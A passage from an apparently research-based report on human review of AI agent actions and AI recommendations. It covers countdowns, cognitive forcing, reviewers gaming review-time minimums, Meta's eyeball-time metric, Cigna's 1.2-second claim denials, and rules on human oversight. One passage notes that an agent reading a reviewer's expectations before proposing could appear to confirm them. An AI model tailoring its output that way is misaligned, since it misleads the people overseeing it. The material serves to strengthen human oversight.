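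Doctors with the guidance found at least one adenoma in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% without it. Observation times were 8.4 minutes with the guidance and 8.0 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the doctors who had rarely looked at the edges before the trial improved, which supports the idea that the tones corrected a specific fault in how they searched. The doctors knew which group each patient was in, and the trial found no gain for advanced adenomas.

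A countdown on the "Approve" button would not correct a software reviewer's habit of skimming the end of every diff, but a tool that returned the reviewer to the lines they had scrolled past too quickly might. Some AI systems for colonoscopy already work this way. When a doctor withdraws the camera too fast, these systems give a warning and show the last images from before the camera sped up until the doctor has gone back to that place.

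### Dialogs that make people attend

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues (2013) tested security dialogs that temporarily blocked the risky choice while drawing attention to the important text. In two experiments, participants doing an online task were shown what looked like a request from their operating system to install a plug-in. Those who saw the blocking dialogs were significantly less likely to ignore clues that the software might be harmful.

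Their third experiment tested habituation. Participants repeatedly answered the same kind of dialog while the highlighted field contained nothing useful, and then critical information appeared in that field. Participants who saw the blocking dialogs were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary one. The dialogs both blocked the choice and pointed to the text, so the result doesn't show that a blank countdown would work as well.

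Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied a similar idea to advice from AI systems. They used the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that compel people to think before they accept a suggestion, and tested three of them in an experiment with 199 participants:

- People gave their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.
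- People had to wait before the suggestion appeared.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance, which means accepting the AI's suggestion when it is wrong, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. The designs that reduced it most were also the least liked, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The waiting design delayed the AI's suggestion, so people first had time to work on the problem alone. A countdown on an approval button usually starts with the agent's proposal already on the screen, so reviewers get no time to form their own view before seeing it.

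### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Newer studies of doctors are less encouraging about this approach. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that people, including experienced clinicians, deferred more to an AI system's recommendation when they saw it first. That suggests doctors should commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, though deferring less would not necessarily improve their decisions.

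In a trial by Schlicker and colleagues (2026) in *npj Digital Medicine*, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while the AI system advising them became steadily less reliable. Recording their judgement first did not improve the physicians' overall accuracy, according to Bihorac (2026) in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, even though such conditions should favour people who form their own view. Bihorac, a physician who teaches the use of AI in medicine, also describes a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) with 70 physicians. Their reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physicians gave theirs first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

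Forcing can reduce overreliance without improving overall accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and anyone who rejects its suggestion in the other 20 gets the answer right.

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 76 of 80 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84 |
| Own view first | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 |

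People who committed to an answer first accepted a third fewer wrong suggestions but got four fewer answers right, because they also rejected more good ones. In approval terms, the catch rate rose from 40% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%. Their ability to tell good suggestions from bad hardly changed (*d′* fell from 1.4 in the first row to 1.3 in the second). A reviewer's mistakes are rarely equally serious. If wrongly approving an action could destroy a customer database and wrongly rejecting one causes a minute's delay, the second row is the better result.

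A physician who answers first should also hide that answer from the AI system. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from Everett's trial, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, while the two lists overlapped completely in 3% of cases when the AI went first. An agent that reads a reviewer's expectations before it writes its proposal could likewise appear to confirm them.

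### What a five-second delay costs

For a developer who gets 100 prompts a day, a five-second wait at each one adds up to a little over eight minutes a day, or about 31 hours over 220 working days.

A countdown adds at most its full length to a decision, and it adds nothing when the reviewer would have taken longer anyway. In the invented set of 1,000 decisions used earlier to find a threshold, about two-thirds took more than five seconds. A five-second countdown would add an average of about 1.1 seconds per decision, or less than two minutes per 100 prompts. For familiar shell commands that normally take a second and a half, it would add nearly six minutes per 100 prompts. These figures leave out the harm from breaking the developer's concentration, which may be greater than the harm from waiting.

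Whether the time is well spent depends on how many bad requests it stops:

waiting time per extra bad request caught = *d* / (*b* × *g*)

Here *d* is the delay, *b* is the share of bad requests, as before, and *g* is the rise in the catch rate that the delay produces. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad and a five-second delay raises the catch rate by five percentage points. Reviewers then spend 100,000 seconds waiting, almost 28 hours, per additional bad request caught. If an automated filter has removed most of the harmless requests and 4% of the remainder are bad, the same delay adds about 42 minutes of waiting per extra catch. Delaying every prompt is therefore hard to justify as a way to make reviewers think, but delaying only the few that a filter has flagged may take little time per extra catch.

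The gain *g* is the weak point of the calculation because nobody can look it up. If the countdown doesn't make reviewers think, *g* is zero and the delay isn't worth imposing, however little it costs. Reviewers can also wait out the countdown without reading, which the next section covers. A lock also removes evidence, since the log will no longer contain the two-second approvals that would have revealed a reviewer who wasn't reading.

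### Asking for something that depends on the content

A tool can instead ask the reviewer to supply a fact from the request, such as by typing the name of the folder to be deleted or choosing from a list the server that will receive the data. Unlike with a countdown, the reviewer can get this wrong. A wrong answer stops the approval and shows the organisation that the reviewer had not taken in the fact. A reviewer who already understands the request can answer at once, without waiting.

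A trial by Fan and colleagues (2026) of fourth-year medical students in China suggests that good questions help more than time alone. One group used an AI tutor that asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the tutors were withdrawn, 24.6% of these students solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers and 9% of those who had worked through the hard cases alone. The trial measured learning rather than review, used a single test case, lost about a fifth of its 496 students before the analysis and has not been peer reviewed. Still, the result for students who worked alone is a reason not to assume that people left alone with a hard problem will solve it.

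The designer of such a question has to know in advance which fact matters. In the invoice-rows case, a reviewer asked for the recipient's name would type the auditor's name correctly and approve, because the violation lay in how the attachment had been made. The question might even make things worse by directing attention to a detail that was in order. Answering the same question every time also becomes a habit, and reviewers can copy the answer from the screen without thinking.

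These strengths and weaknesses suit the devices to different situations:

| Situation | Suitable device |
|---|---|
| A prompt can appear while the reviewer is typing or clicking | A delay of about a second |
| A rare, irreversible action depends on one fact that the tool can identify | A question about that fact |
| Reviewers have to search long material and know what to look for | A minimum average time, with guidance on where to look |
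| The same harmless action comes up many times a day | Neither a delay nor a question, and if possible no prompt |

An organisation can test a delay before imposing it on everybody by randomly assigning prompts, some with planted errors, to a one-second or ten-second countdown and comparing the catch and false-alarm rates. With random assignment, differences between fast and slow reviewers can't produce the result, as they could have when Barclay and colleagues compared 12 doctors.

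## How reviewers respond when their speed is monitored

A randomised test of a countdown measures how reviewers behave while the rule is new. They may behave differently once they have learned how to satisfy it, or once a manager starts to judge them by their times. Gaming a measure means changing behaviour to satisfy it without doing what it stands for. For example, a reviewer games a ten-second minimum by waiting ten seconds and then approving a request without reading it.

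### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, originally stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes", according to a historical note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns genuine correlations that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, rather than accidental correlations.

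The correlation between fast approvals and unread ones is of this kind. It holds while reviewers have no reason to care how long they take. In the earlier example, 90% of unread approvals and 15% of read ones took less than three seconds. Suppose the manager of the team that left 600 of its 1,000 approvals unread tells reviewers to explain any approval made in under three seconds, and they respond by pausing a little longer on four-fifths of the requests they would have approved quickly without reading.

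| | Before the announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Unread approvals under 3 s | 540 of 600 | 108 of 600 |
| Read approvals under 3 s | 60 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| Unread share estimated from the times | 60% | 2% |
| Actual unread share | 60% | 60% |

The manager would see an almost complete cure, although nobody has read anything more.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that would appear on it. The scores no longer showed what pupils had learned, as Goodhart's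 law predicts, and the teaching also got worse, which is the wider damage Campbell described. In approvals, the equivalent harm would be reviewers concentrating on how long they take instead of on the request.

### What minimum times encourage

The simplest response to a minimum review time is to wait, or to open an item, do something else and come back to approve it. If a lock blocks approval for ten seconds, a reviewer can also open twenty requests in separate tabs so that the locks run out together, which cuts the total wait from 200 seconds to ten. A lock that counts down only while its prompt is in front prevents this, but the reviewer can still wait without looking at the prompt.

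A rule about averages is easier to satisfy than a lock. If reviewers must average 30 seconds per request, someone who approves nine requests in 5 seconds each and leaves a tenth open for 4 minutes 15 seconds meets the rule exactly. A median, or an average that leaves out long idle periods, would expose the fast approvals.

Reviewers can also avoid the prompt by saving a rule that lets a type of command run without asking, as many Claude Code users already do. If a countdown leads people to save more of these rules, the log will contain fewer hasty approvals because fewer requests reach a person.

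Compulsory online training with a minimum time has the same weakness. An employee can start a video, mute it and leave, and still be recorded as having completed the course. Compliance with the colonoscopy policy was also nearly complete, yet doctors found no more polyps. They may still have spent the extra time in good faith.

The bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people from its wealth- and investment-management unit in May 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). Its disclosures to the US brokerage regulator cite allegations of "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". InvestmentNews notes that the disclosures do not make clear whether the employees were working from home. It also reports that devices that imitate activity, often called mouse movers or mouse jigglers, sell for less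 than $20.

The disclosures record an employer's allegations, and they don't show what the bank was measuring or what the employees hoped to gain. The case is evidence that people fake activity records, but not of how many do. It matters for review times because a mouse mover defeats an idle cutoff. In the invented log of the 40-line script, a device that moved the cursor every few seconds would have raised the active time from 38 seconds to five minutes.

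### What speed targets encourage

A speed target encourages reviewers to make whichever decision is quickest. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason, hurried reviewers will tend to approve, as the patent examiners with less time seem to have done.

Targets also affect which items people choose. A reviewer can complete 30 small changes an hour if each takes 2 minutes, but only two large ones if each takes 30 minutes. Reviewers judged by reviews per hour therefore have good reason to leave the large changes for colleagues. If the clock counts only the time an item spends waiting for the reviewer, they can also stop it by sending the item back with a trivial question.

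AI agents can create the same pressure without any formal target. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% over one year, with agentic AI accounting for more than 80% of the growth. The number of significant lines of code in each change submitted by a person rose by 105.9%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines, and reviewers with the same hours would have about a third as much time to read each one. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands waiting. Managers are likely to want faster reviews, and the easiest way for reviewers to speed up is to read less.

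### Meta's "eyeball time"

Meta (2022) described how the company tried to speed up code review while guarding against rubber-stamping, which means approving something without checking it. In early 2021, the median proposed change, or diff, waited only a few hours for reviewers, but the slowest quarter could take as much as a day longer. A company survey found that the longer a developer's slowest quarter of diffs took, the less satisfied the developer was. Meta therefore aimed to reduce the waiting time at the 75th percentile, the point that separates the slowest quarter from the rest.

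As a guard, it tracked eyeball time, the total time reviewers spend looking at a diff. Meta reasoned that if reviewers met the goal by rubber-stamping, eyeball time would fall. The company then reported on three tools:

- A feature that offered reviewers another diff as soon as they finished one raised the number of review actions per day by 17%.
- A new system for suggesting reviewers increased the diffs reviewed within 24 hours by 1.5%.
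- Nudgebot, which sends a message to the people most likely to review an overdue diff, cut the average waiting time by 7% and the proportion of diffs that waited more than three days by 12%.

Meta's account included no results for eyeball time. The omission matters most for the first tool, which copied how streaming services lead viewers from one episode to the next. A 17% rise in review actions could mean that reviewers lost less time between diffs or spent less time on each one.

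*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) describes a randomised experiment with Nudgebot on more than 30,000 engineers. Nudges cut the time in review by 6.8% and the time to a reviewer's first action by 9.9%, with no statistically significant change in how long reviewers looked at diffs. DX's newsletter summary, *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, adds that the experiment lasted 28 days and assigned engineers who often reviewed each other's work to the same experimental condition.

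This is reasonable evidence that nudges shortened the queue without much effect on how long reviewers spent reading. A small fall in eyeball time could have gone undetected, and an unchanged average could hide some reviewers looking less while others looked more. Meta used the measure to compare two versions of a tool across thousands of people, so no individual had much to gain by leaving a page open. Reviewers would have more reason to do that if eyeball time were a personal target.

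By late 2024, Meta was treating a rise in the time reviewers spent looking at diffs as a problem. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a patch (a small code change) to fix the problem. In a randomised trial, reviewers who saw these patches spent more time looking at diffs. The increase was 6.7% in the paper's results, although its text gives 5.5%. Engineers said they felt obliged to read and check the AI's patch before accepting the diff.

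Meta withdrew the feature, then collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to. In a second trial, viewing time increased by 1.24%, which could easily be due to chance. In both trials, authors applied AI patches to about the same share of comments that called for a fix (10.7% and 10.5%).

The danger that the paper's "safety trials" tested for was delay. At least part of the additional time in the first trial was scrutiny, since a second person was checking code written by an AI system. Collapsing the patches may have moved that check to a later stage, because a patch that the author accepts becomes part of the next version of the diff. It may also have removed some of the checking. The trials did not count faults in the accepted patches, so they can't show whether any scrutiny was lost.

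In the 2026 Meta paper *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues give eyeball time a smaller role. They tested a procedure for the 5% of diffs that a model rated most likely to cause an incident. For a random half of 15,794 such diffs, the tool added an expert reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to proceed without resolving the risk. The researchers set goals for the risk score and for how often authors abandoned a diff, and tracked time as one signal among several.

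| Measure | Change with the extra reviewer and warning |
|---|---|
| Diffs abandoned by their authors | +13.1% |
| Diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Comments | +6.2% |
| Reviewer eyeball time | +1.0% |
| Time from publication to completion | +0.5% |

Eyeball time barely changed, while comments and abandoned diffs rose much more. A manager who tracked only eyeball time would have concluded that the procedure made almost no difference.

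The risk score can also be gamed. A diff that scores below the threshold doesn't need the additional reviewer, so authors have a reason to rework their code until the score drops. Some will make the code safer, and others may only lower the model's estimate. Incidents caused by the finished code would be a better test, but the trial did not report them.

### Signs of gaming in the records

An organisation that has a minimum review time can look for four patterns in its logs. Each has an innocent explanation that the analyst should rule out first.

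| Pattern | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals bunch just after the minimum | Reviewers are waiting for the button | They had finished reading and had to wait |
| Time doesn't increase with the item's length | Reviewers aren't reading the longer items | They check the same one detail on every item |
| Nobody scrolls a long item during the wait | The rest of it never appeared | They read it in another tool |
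| Many approvals take almost exactly the same time | A script is pressing the button | One click approved a batch, and the tool gave every item the same time |

A lack of scrolling is usually the strongest of these signs, because it identifies text that the reviewer can't have read in the review tool. Review times that don't vary with length are also easy to check. If reviewers used to take about 10 seconds plus two seconds a line, and now take 11 seconds for both 5-line and 100-line changes, the extra time per line has fallen to zero.

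Bunching takes more work to measure. The analyst estimates how many approvals would have come just after the minimum without it, and compares that number with the actual count. Suppose that a tool with a ten-second lock records these approvals:

| Decision time | Approvals | Predicted from the later bins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 s | 220 | 40 |
| 11 to 12 s | 55 | 39 |
| 12 to 13 s | 37 | 38 |
| 13 to 14 s | 39 | 37 |
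| 14 to 15 s | 35 | 36 |
| 15 to 16 s | 35 | 35 |

The predictions come from a straight line through the last four rows, extended back to ten seconds. The analyst leaves the second row out of the calculation because it probably includes people who were waiting for the button but clicked a little late. The excess in the first second is:

excess = observed − predicted = 220 − 40 = 180

Based on the later times, we would expect about 40 approvals in that second, but there were 220, so about 82% of them (180) are excess. Chance can't explain the excess, because a count that averages 40 would normally vary by only about six either way. The main uncertainty is the prediction of 40. If the true figure without a lock were 80, the excess would be 140.

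The excess shows only how many approvals the lock probably delayed, not how many were unread. A careful reviewer who needs six seconds to read a 25-word request would have approved it then, but the lock makes them wait until the button works, which puts the approval in the 10-to-11-second row. If all 180 additional approvals were of this kind, the table would look the same.

Sorting the approvals by request length helps separate the two explanations. Suppose that 150 of the 220 were for requests of 25 words or fewer, and 70 were for requests of at least 100 words that the reviewer had not seen before. A reader who manages 400 words a minute needs 15 seconds for 100 words, so the reviewers had not read those 70 requests in full. The other 150 remain unexplained, and the analyst would need planted errors to learn anything about them.

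Gaming should leave a different pattern if the organisation announces a threshold without a lock. Reviewers can still approve faster than the threshold, so there should be a gap just below it and a peak just above it. An analyst with records from before the announcement can check whether the number of approvals missing below the threshold roughly matches the excess above it.

### Making a measure harder to game

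An organisation can keep its time threshold private so that reviewers can't just wait until they have passed it. Reviewers may still work it out by comparing the times of colleagues a manager has questioned with the times of those the manager hasn't. They also can't learn what the organisation expects from a threshold they aren't told.

Using several signals makes faking more laborious if each signal takes a different kind of effort to fake. A mouse mover produces both active time and cursor movement, so adding cursor movement to active time doesn't help. Scroll position and catch rates on planted errors are more useful additions because waiting alone does not affect them. In a second trial by Paraspatki and colleagues, a better method of choosing the additional reviewer raised eyeball time by 10.8%, but did not significantly change the total number of comments or the share of diffs that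 ended below the risk threshold. Measuring time alone would have made the new method look more effective than it did on the other measures. Campbell expected that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, but acknowledged that an earlier writer doubted it.

Judging teams instead of individuals weakens the incentive to cheat, because one person's times barely affect the total. Approval times are also better evidence about a team than about any one approval. However, Ben, the hypothetical reviewer who approves everything, could go unnoticed in a team of ten careful colleagues. A manager who has to answer for the team's figure may also tell everyone to delay their clicks, in which case the whole team would be cheating.

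Outcomes are the hardest thing to fake, and Meta relies on them for its automated reviewer of low-risk diffs. Adams and colleagues report that the diffs it reviewed were later reversed a third as often as other diffs and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The comparison does not show that the automated reviewer is better than people, because the system selects diffs that already look safe. Some sources of AI-written changes qualify for automatic approval only after 60 days with no incidents, few reversals and few human rejections. The rejection count is the weak criterion, because people who approve without reading reject very little.

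Outcomes are also too rare to use for grading individuals. Suppose a careful reviewer's approvals lead to an average of two incidents a year and a careless reviewer's lead to four. The careful reviewer would still have at least as many incidents as the careless one in about 27% of years, by chance. Planted errors give results on individual reviewers sooner, within the limits described earlier.

Whichever measure an organisation chooses, someone who gains nothing from a good result should check it. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that contractors were teaching the test.

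### The case against monitoring

Timing every approval has drawbacks even if nobody cheats. Reviewers who know that a manager can see each decision time may divide their attention between the request and the clock. Fast readers may feel they have to appear slower, and slow readers may hurry. A rule with both a minimum time and a speed target can put the same person under both pressures. Being timed can be stressful, and it makes the job harder without giving reviewers any more information about the request.

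Unfair accusations are a greater threat to trust. In the earlier example of a team that approved only 10% of changes without reading them, a manager who challenged every approval under three seconds would have been wrong 135 times out of 225. A reviewer who had checked the change in a code editor, and then had to defend a two-second click, might reasonably decide to leave the page open longer next time, and the organisation would no longer have an accurate record.

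Monitoring might also discourage reviewers from admitting that they have become less careful. Many people told Salerno and colleagues that they had, but they would have much less reason to tell an employer who uses review times against them. Employers may therefore lose an easy and direct way to learn what monitoring is meant to show.

Even a friendly reminder can irritate people. According to DX, after Nudgebot's first trial with 15 volunteer teams, Meta let developers opt out, reworded the messages and grouped them to reduce noise. Nudgebot only reminded people about overdue work, so messages about how carefully they reviewed it would probably need to be more tactful.

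These objections are weaker when the organisation uses the times to judge prompts and screens instead of people, as hospitals can do with alerts, because nobody then has to explain their times. An organisation could also delete individual times after a few weeks and keep only group figures, but it could not then tell an auditor or a court how long a particular person spent on a particular approval.

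## Review times as evidence in audits and legal disputes

People outside an organisation may ask for its review times when they suspect that whoever signed a decision did not really make it. Two well-known disputes involve review times, with a figure of 1.2 seconds for health insurance claims in the United States and 20 seconds for air strikes in Gaza. The first figure comes from company records and the second from an officer's memory, so they don't support the same kind of conclusion.

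### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a company doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to check whether a patient's diagnosis was on its list of accepted conditions for a given test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor for denial. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors accounted for about 264,000 of the denials.

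The article doesn't explain how the 1.2-second average was calculated. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or 0.2 seconds per claim. The average is therefore probably the time logged for many batches divided by the number of claims in them, in which case no individual claim has its own decision time.

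An average can still limit how many claims received a proper review, because long reviews use up the total quickly:

share of claims that took at least *T* seconds ≤ average time / *T*

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's doctors would have spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials made through its PxDx system. At most 2% of the claims could have taken a minute or more, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest, and at most 12% could have taken ten seconds or more. If the average is accurate and the doctors did not look at the claims in another program, it is strong evidence that they did not read the patients' files. Alan Muney, whose team created the system, told ProPublica that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He said that individual reviews would require many more doctors, and that reviewing a cheap claim could cost more than paying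 it.

The 1.2-second review time does not show that the denials were wrong. A claim that fails a sound medical rule may deserve rejection however quickly someone signs the denial. An investigator has to look at outcomes to find the mistakes. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, and he appealed until an outside doctor found the test medically necessary and Cigna paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, so appeals would cover only a small share of them.

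A congressional committee cited appeals from Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which serve mainly older people. ProPublica reported that patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. PxDx, however, applied to bills for care that patients had already received. People are also more likely to appeal when they have a good case. If patients appealed 5% of 300,000 PxDx denials and 80% of those 15,000 appeals succeeded, the appeals would identify 12,000 mistakes but would not show how many of the other 285,000 denials were wrong.

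Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

### Where the Cigna lawsuits stand

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case, for reasons given in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

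California law allows only a licensed physician, or another competent health professional, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors approved or denied the claims. Drozd was not persuaded, writing that a physician "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm" at an average of 1.2 seconds per request. He was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so he had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. He decided that such short reviews could break the law, without deciding whether they had happened.

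He also ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that Cigna had none for these three. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. A figure about one review process is evidence only about the decisions that went through it, as with agent logs that include approvals by saved rules.

Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went forward because Cigna's own terms called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. In its May 2025 answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure but gave no figure of its own. It also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to decide whether some services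 were medically necessary.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties were coordinating witness interviews with a second PxDx class action in Connecticut. On 30 October, the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million plan members, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The proposed timetable gives Cigna until January 2027 to respond, and the existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. No court has ruled on whether the 1.2-second average is correct.

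### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army adopted its lists after a sample check found them about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

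The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The 20-second figure comes from testimony. One officer estimated how long he usually took, and neither he nor the army has published a log that could confirm it. People judge short periods badly, so the true figure could easily be 10 seconds or 40. The army's reply describes what analysts were required to do but gives no times, and it does not refute the officer because he may have ignored the rules. His account also does not show how other officers worked.

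The most useful part of the testimony is its description of the check, which even an exact log of decision times would not have recorded. If 10 of 100 marked people are not militants, and 9 of those 10 are men, an officer who confirms only that the target is male will catch one of the ten mistakes, whether the check takes 20 seconds or two minutes.

### What the rules require of a human reviewer

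In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article on AI in US government, Spatola (2026) warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". Several existing rules require more than a person's presence but give little guidance on how an organisation can prove that it complied.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data-protection regulators said that a token gesture does not count as involvement. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, similarly requires a medical director to review each health insurance denial individually.

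| Rule | What the human reviewer must do | Evidence of review it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on automated decisions | Have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data | A record of how far, and at what stage, a person was involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, disregard, override or stop a high-risk system | None |
| UK guidance on AI and data protection | Take an active part and weigh the system's recommendation | Whether reviewers routinely agree with the system |
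| California's rule on medical necessity | Be a licensed physician or a competent health professional | None |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on another source's recommendation | None |

None of these rules sets a minimum number of seconds, and only the UK guidance uses something like an override rate. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, decisions may count as fully automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. A high rate of agreement alone doesn't prove a lack of scrutiny. This guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. In a 2025 consultation, the Dutch data-protection authority named time pressure as something that can weaken human intervention.

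Article 14 covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so it will not apply to most coding agents' permission prompts. It is also not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act comes closest to requiring review records for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Two people must verify each match before anyone acts on it. The log must identify them and record when each use of the system began and ended, but it does not have to record how long either person spent on the match.

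Review times can matter in court even where the law doesn't mention them, as Drozd's use of the alleged 1.2-second average shows.

### Approval times as evidence for financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft circulated for comment in autumn 2026, would make review records part of the formal evidence about an AI agent. Its authors include Mike Hsu, a former head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The draft divides agents into five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4. A T2 agent carries out a task with several steps, but a person approves every material action. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

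To claim T2, a bank would need both approval prompts and a log showing that reviewers took time over approvals and sometimes edited or rejected what the agent proposed. If they consistently approved by reflex, the agent would be in T3 whatever its settings. The proposal lists four kinds of evidence: the distribution of approval times, the edit rate, the rejection rate, and whether the prompt named the specific resource the action would affect. It suggests using these alongside planted errors.

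This is more demanding than the legal rules above, but the definition of T2 doesn't state how fast an approval has to be to count as reflexive. Unlike the catch rate for planted errors, the edit and rejection rates also fall as the agent improves, even if reviewers stay careful, so a bank that wants to stay in T2 might encourage trivial edits.

The proposal has no legal force. Under its first level of assurance, a bank compiles its own documents and settings without any testing. An independent assessor runs the tests only at the third level. In April 2026, US banking regulators left AI agents out of their guidance on managing model risk, so banks have no equivalent official standard to follow.

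Many organisations may not have the records to meet such a standard. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the action, the decision, and the times of the notification and the response. The interval between those two times includes time spent waiting in the queue, so the log also needs to record when the content appeared to the reviewer.

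### Limits on collecting data about reviewers

In the EU and the UK, a record of how long a named employee took over a decision is personal data. The employer needs a lawful basis for collecting it, and consent is a weak one because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The employer must also tell employees what the data is for, and may keep only what that purpose requires, for only as long as necessary. Systematic monitoring of staff usually requires a written assessment of the risks to them. National law can add conditions. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

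The EU AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, so an AI tool that an employer uses to score its reviewers' attention would itself need human oversight under Article 14.

Gaze records are more sensitive than click times. The GDPR gives biometric data special protection when an organisation uses it to identify someone. A tracker that records only which lines a reviewer looked at may not meet that condition, but eye movements can also reveal health information, which has the same protection. An employer could reduce the risk by tracking a few volunteers to improve screen layout, then deleting the recordings.

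Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that inferred boredom or frustration from a reviewer's face or typing would probably be illegal. The Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion, and recording which lines were in view does not involve inferring emotions. Employers probably lose little from the ban, since the heart and breathing measures that Dissanayake and colleagues collected did not separate people who fixed silent defects from those who missed them.

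The duty to delete data can conflict with the need to keep evidence. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, and companies that expect a lawsuit in the United States must preserve relevant records. An employer that deletes individual review times on a fixed schedule should therefore be able to stop the deletion when a dispute begins.

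### An audit note on 10,000 approvals

Suppose a company's log covers 25 reviewers from July to September 2026 and contains 10,000 approvals after the auditor removes those made by saved rules. The median time from the content appearing to the click is 4 seconds. The auditor sorts the approvals by what the reviewer had to read and calculates how many came too fast for someone reading 400 words a minute to have read the content.

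| Request | Approvals | Took 4 s or less | Too fast to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to one the reviewer had approved before | 6,200 | 4,000 | Not calculated |
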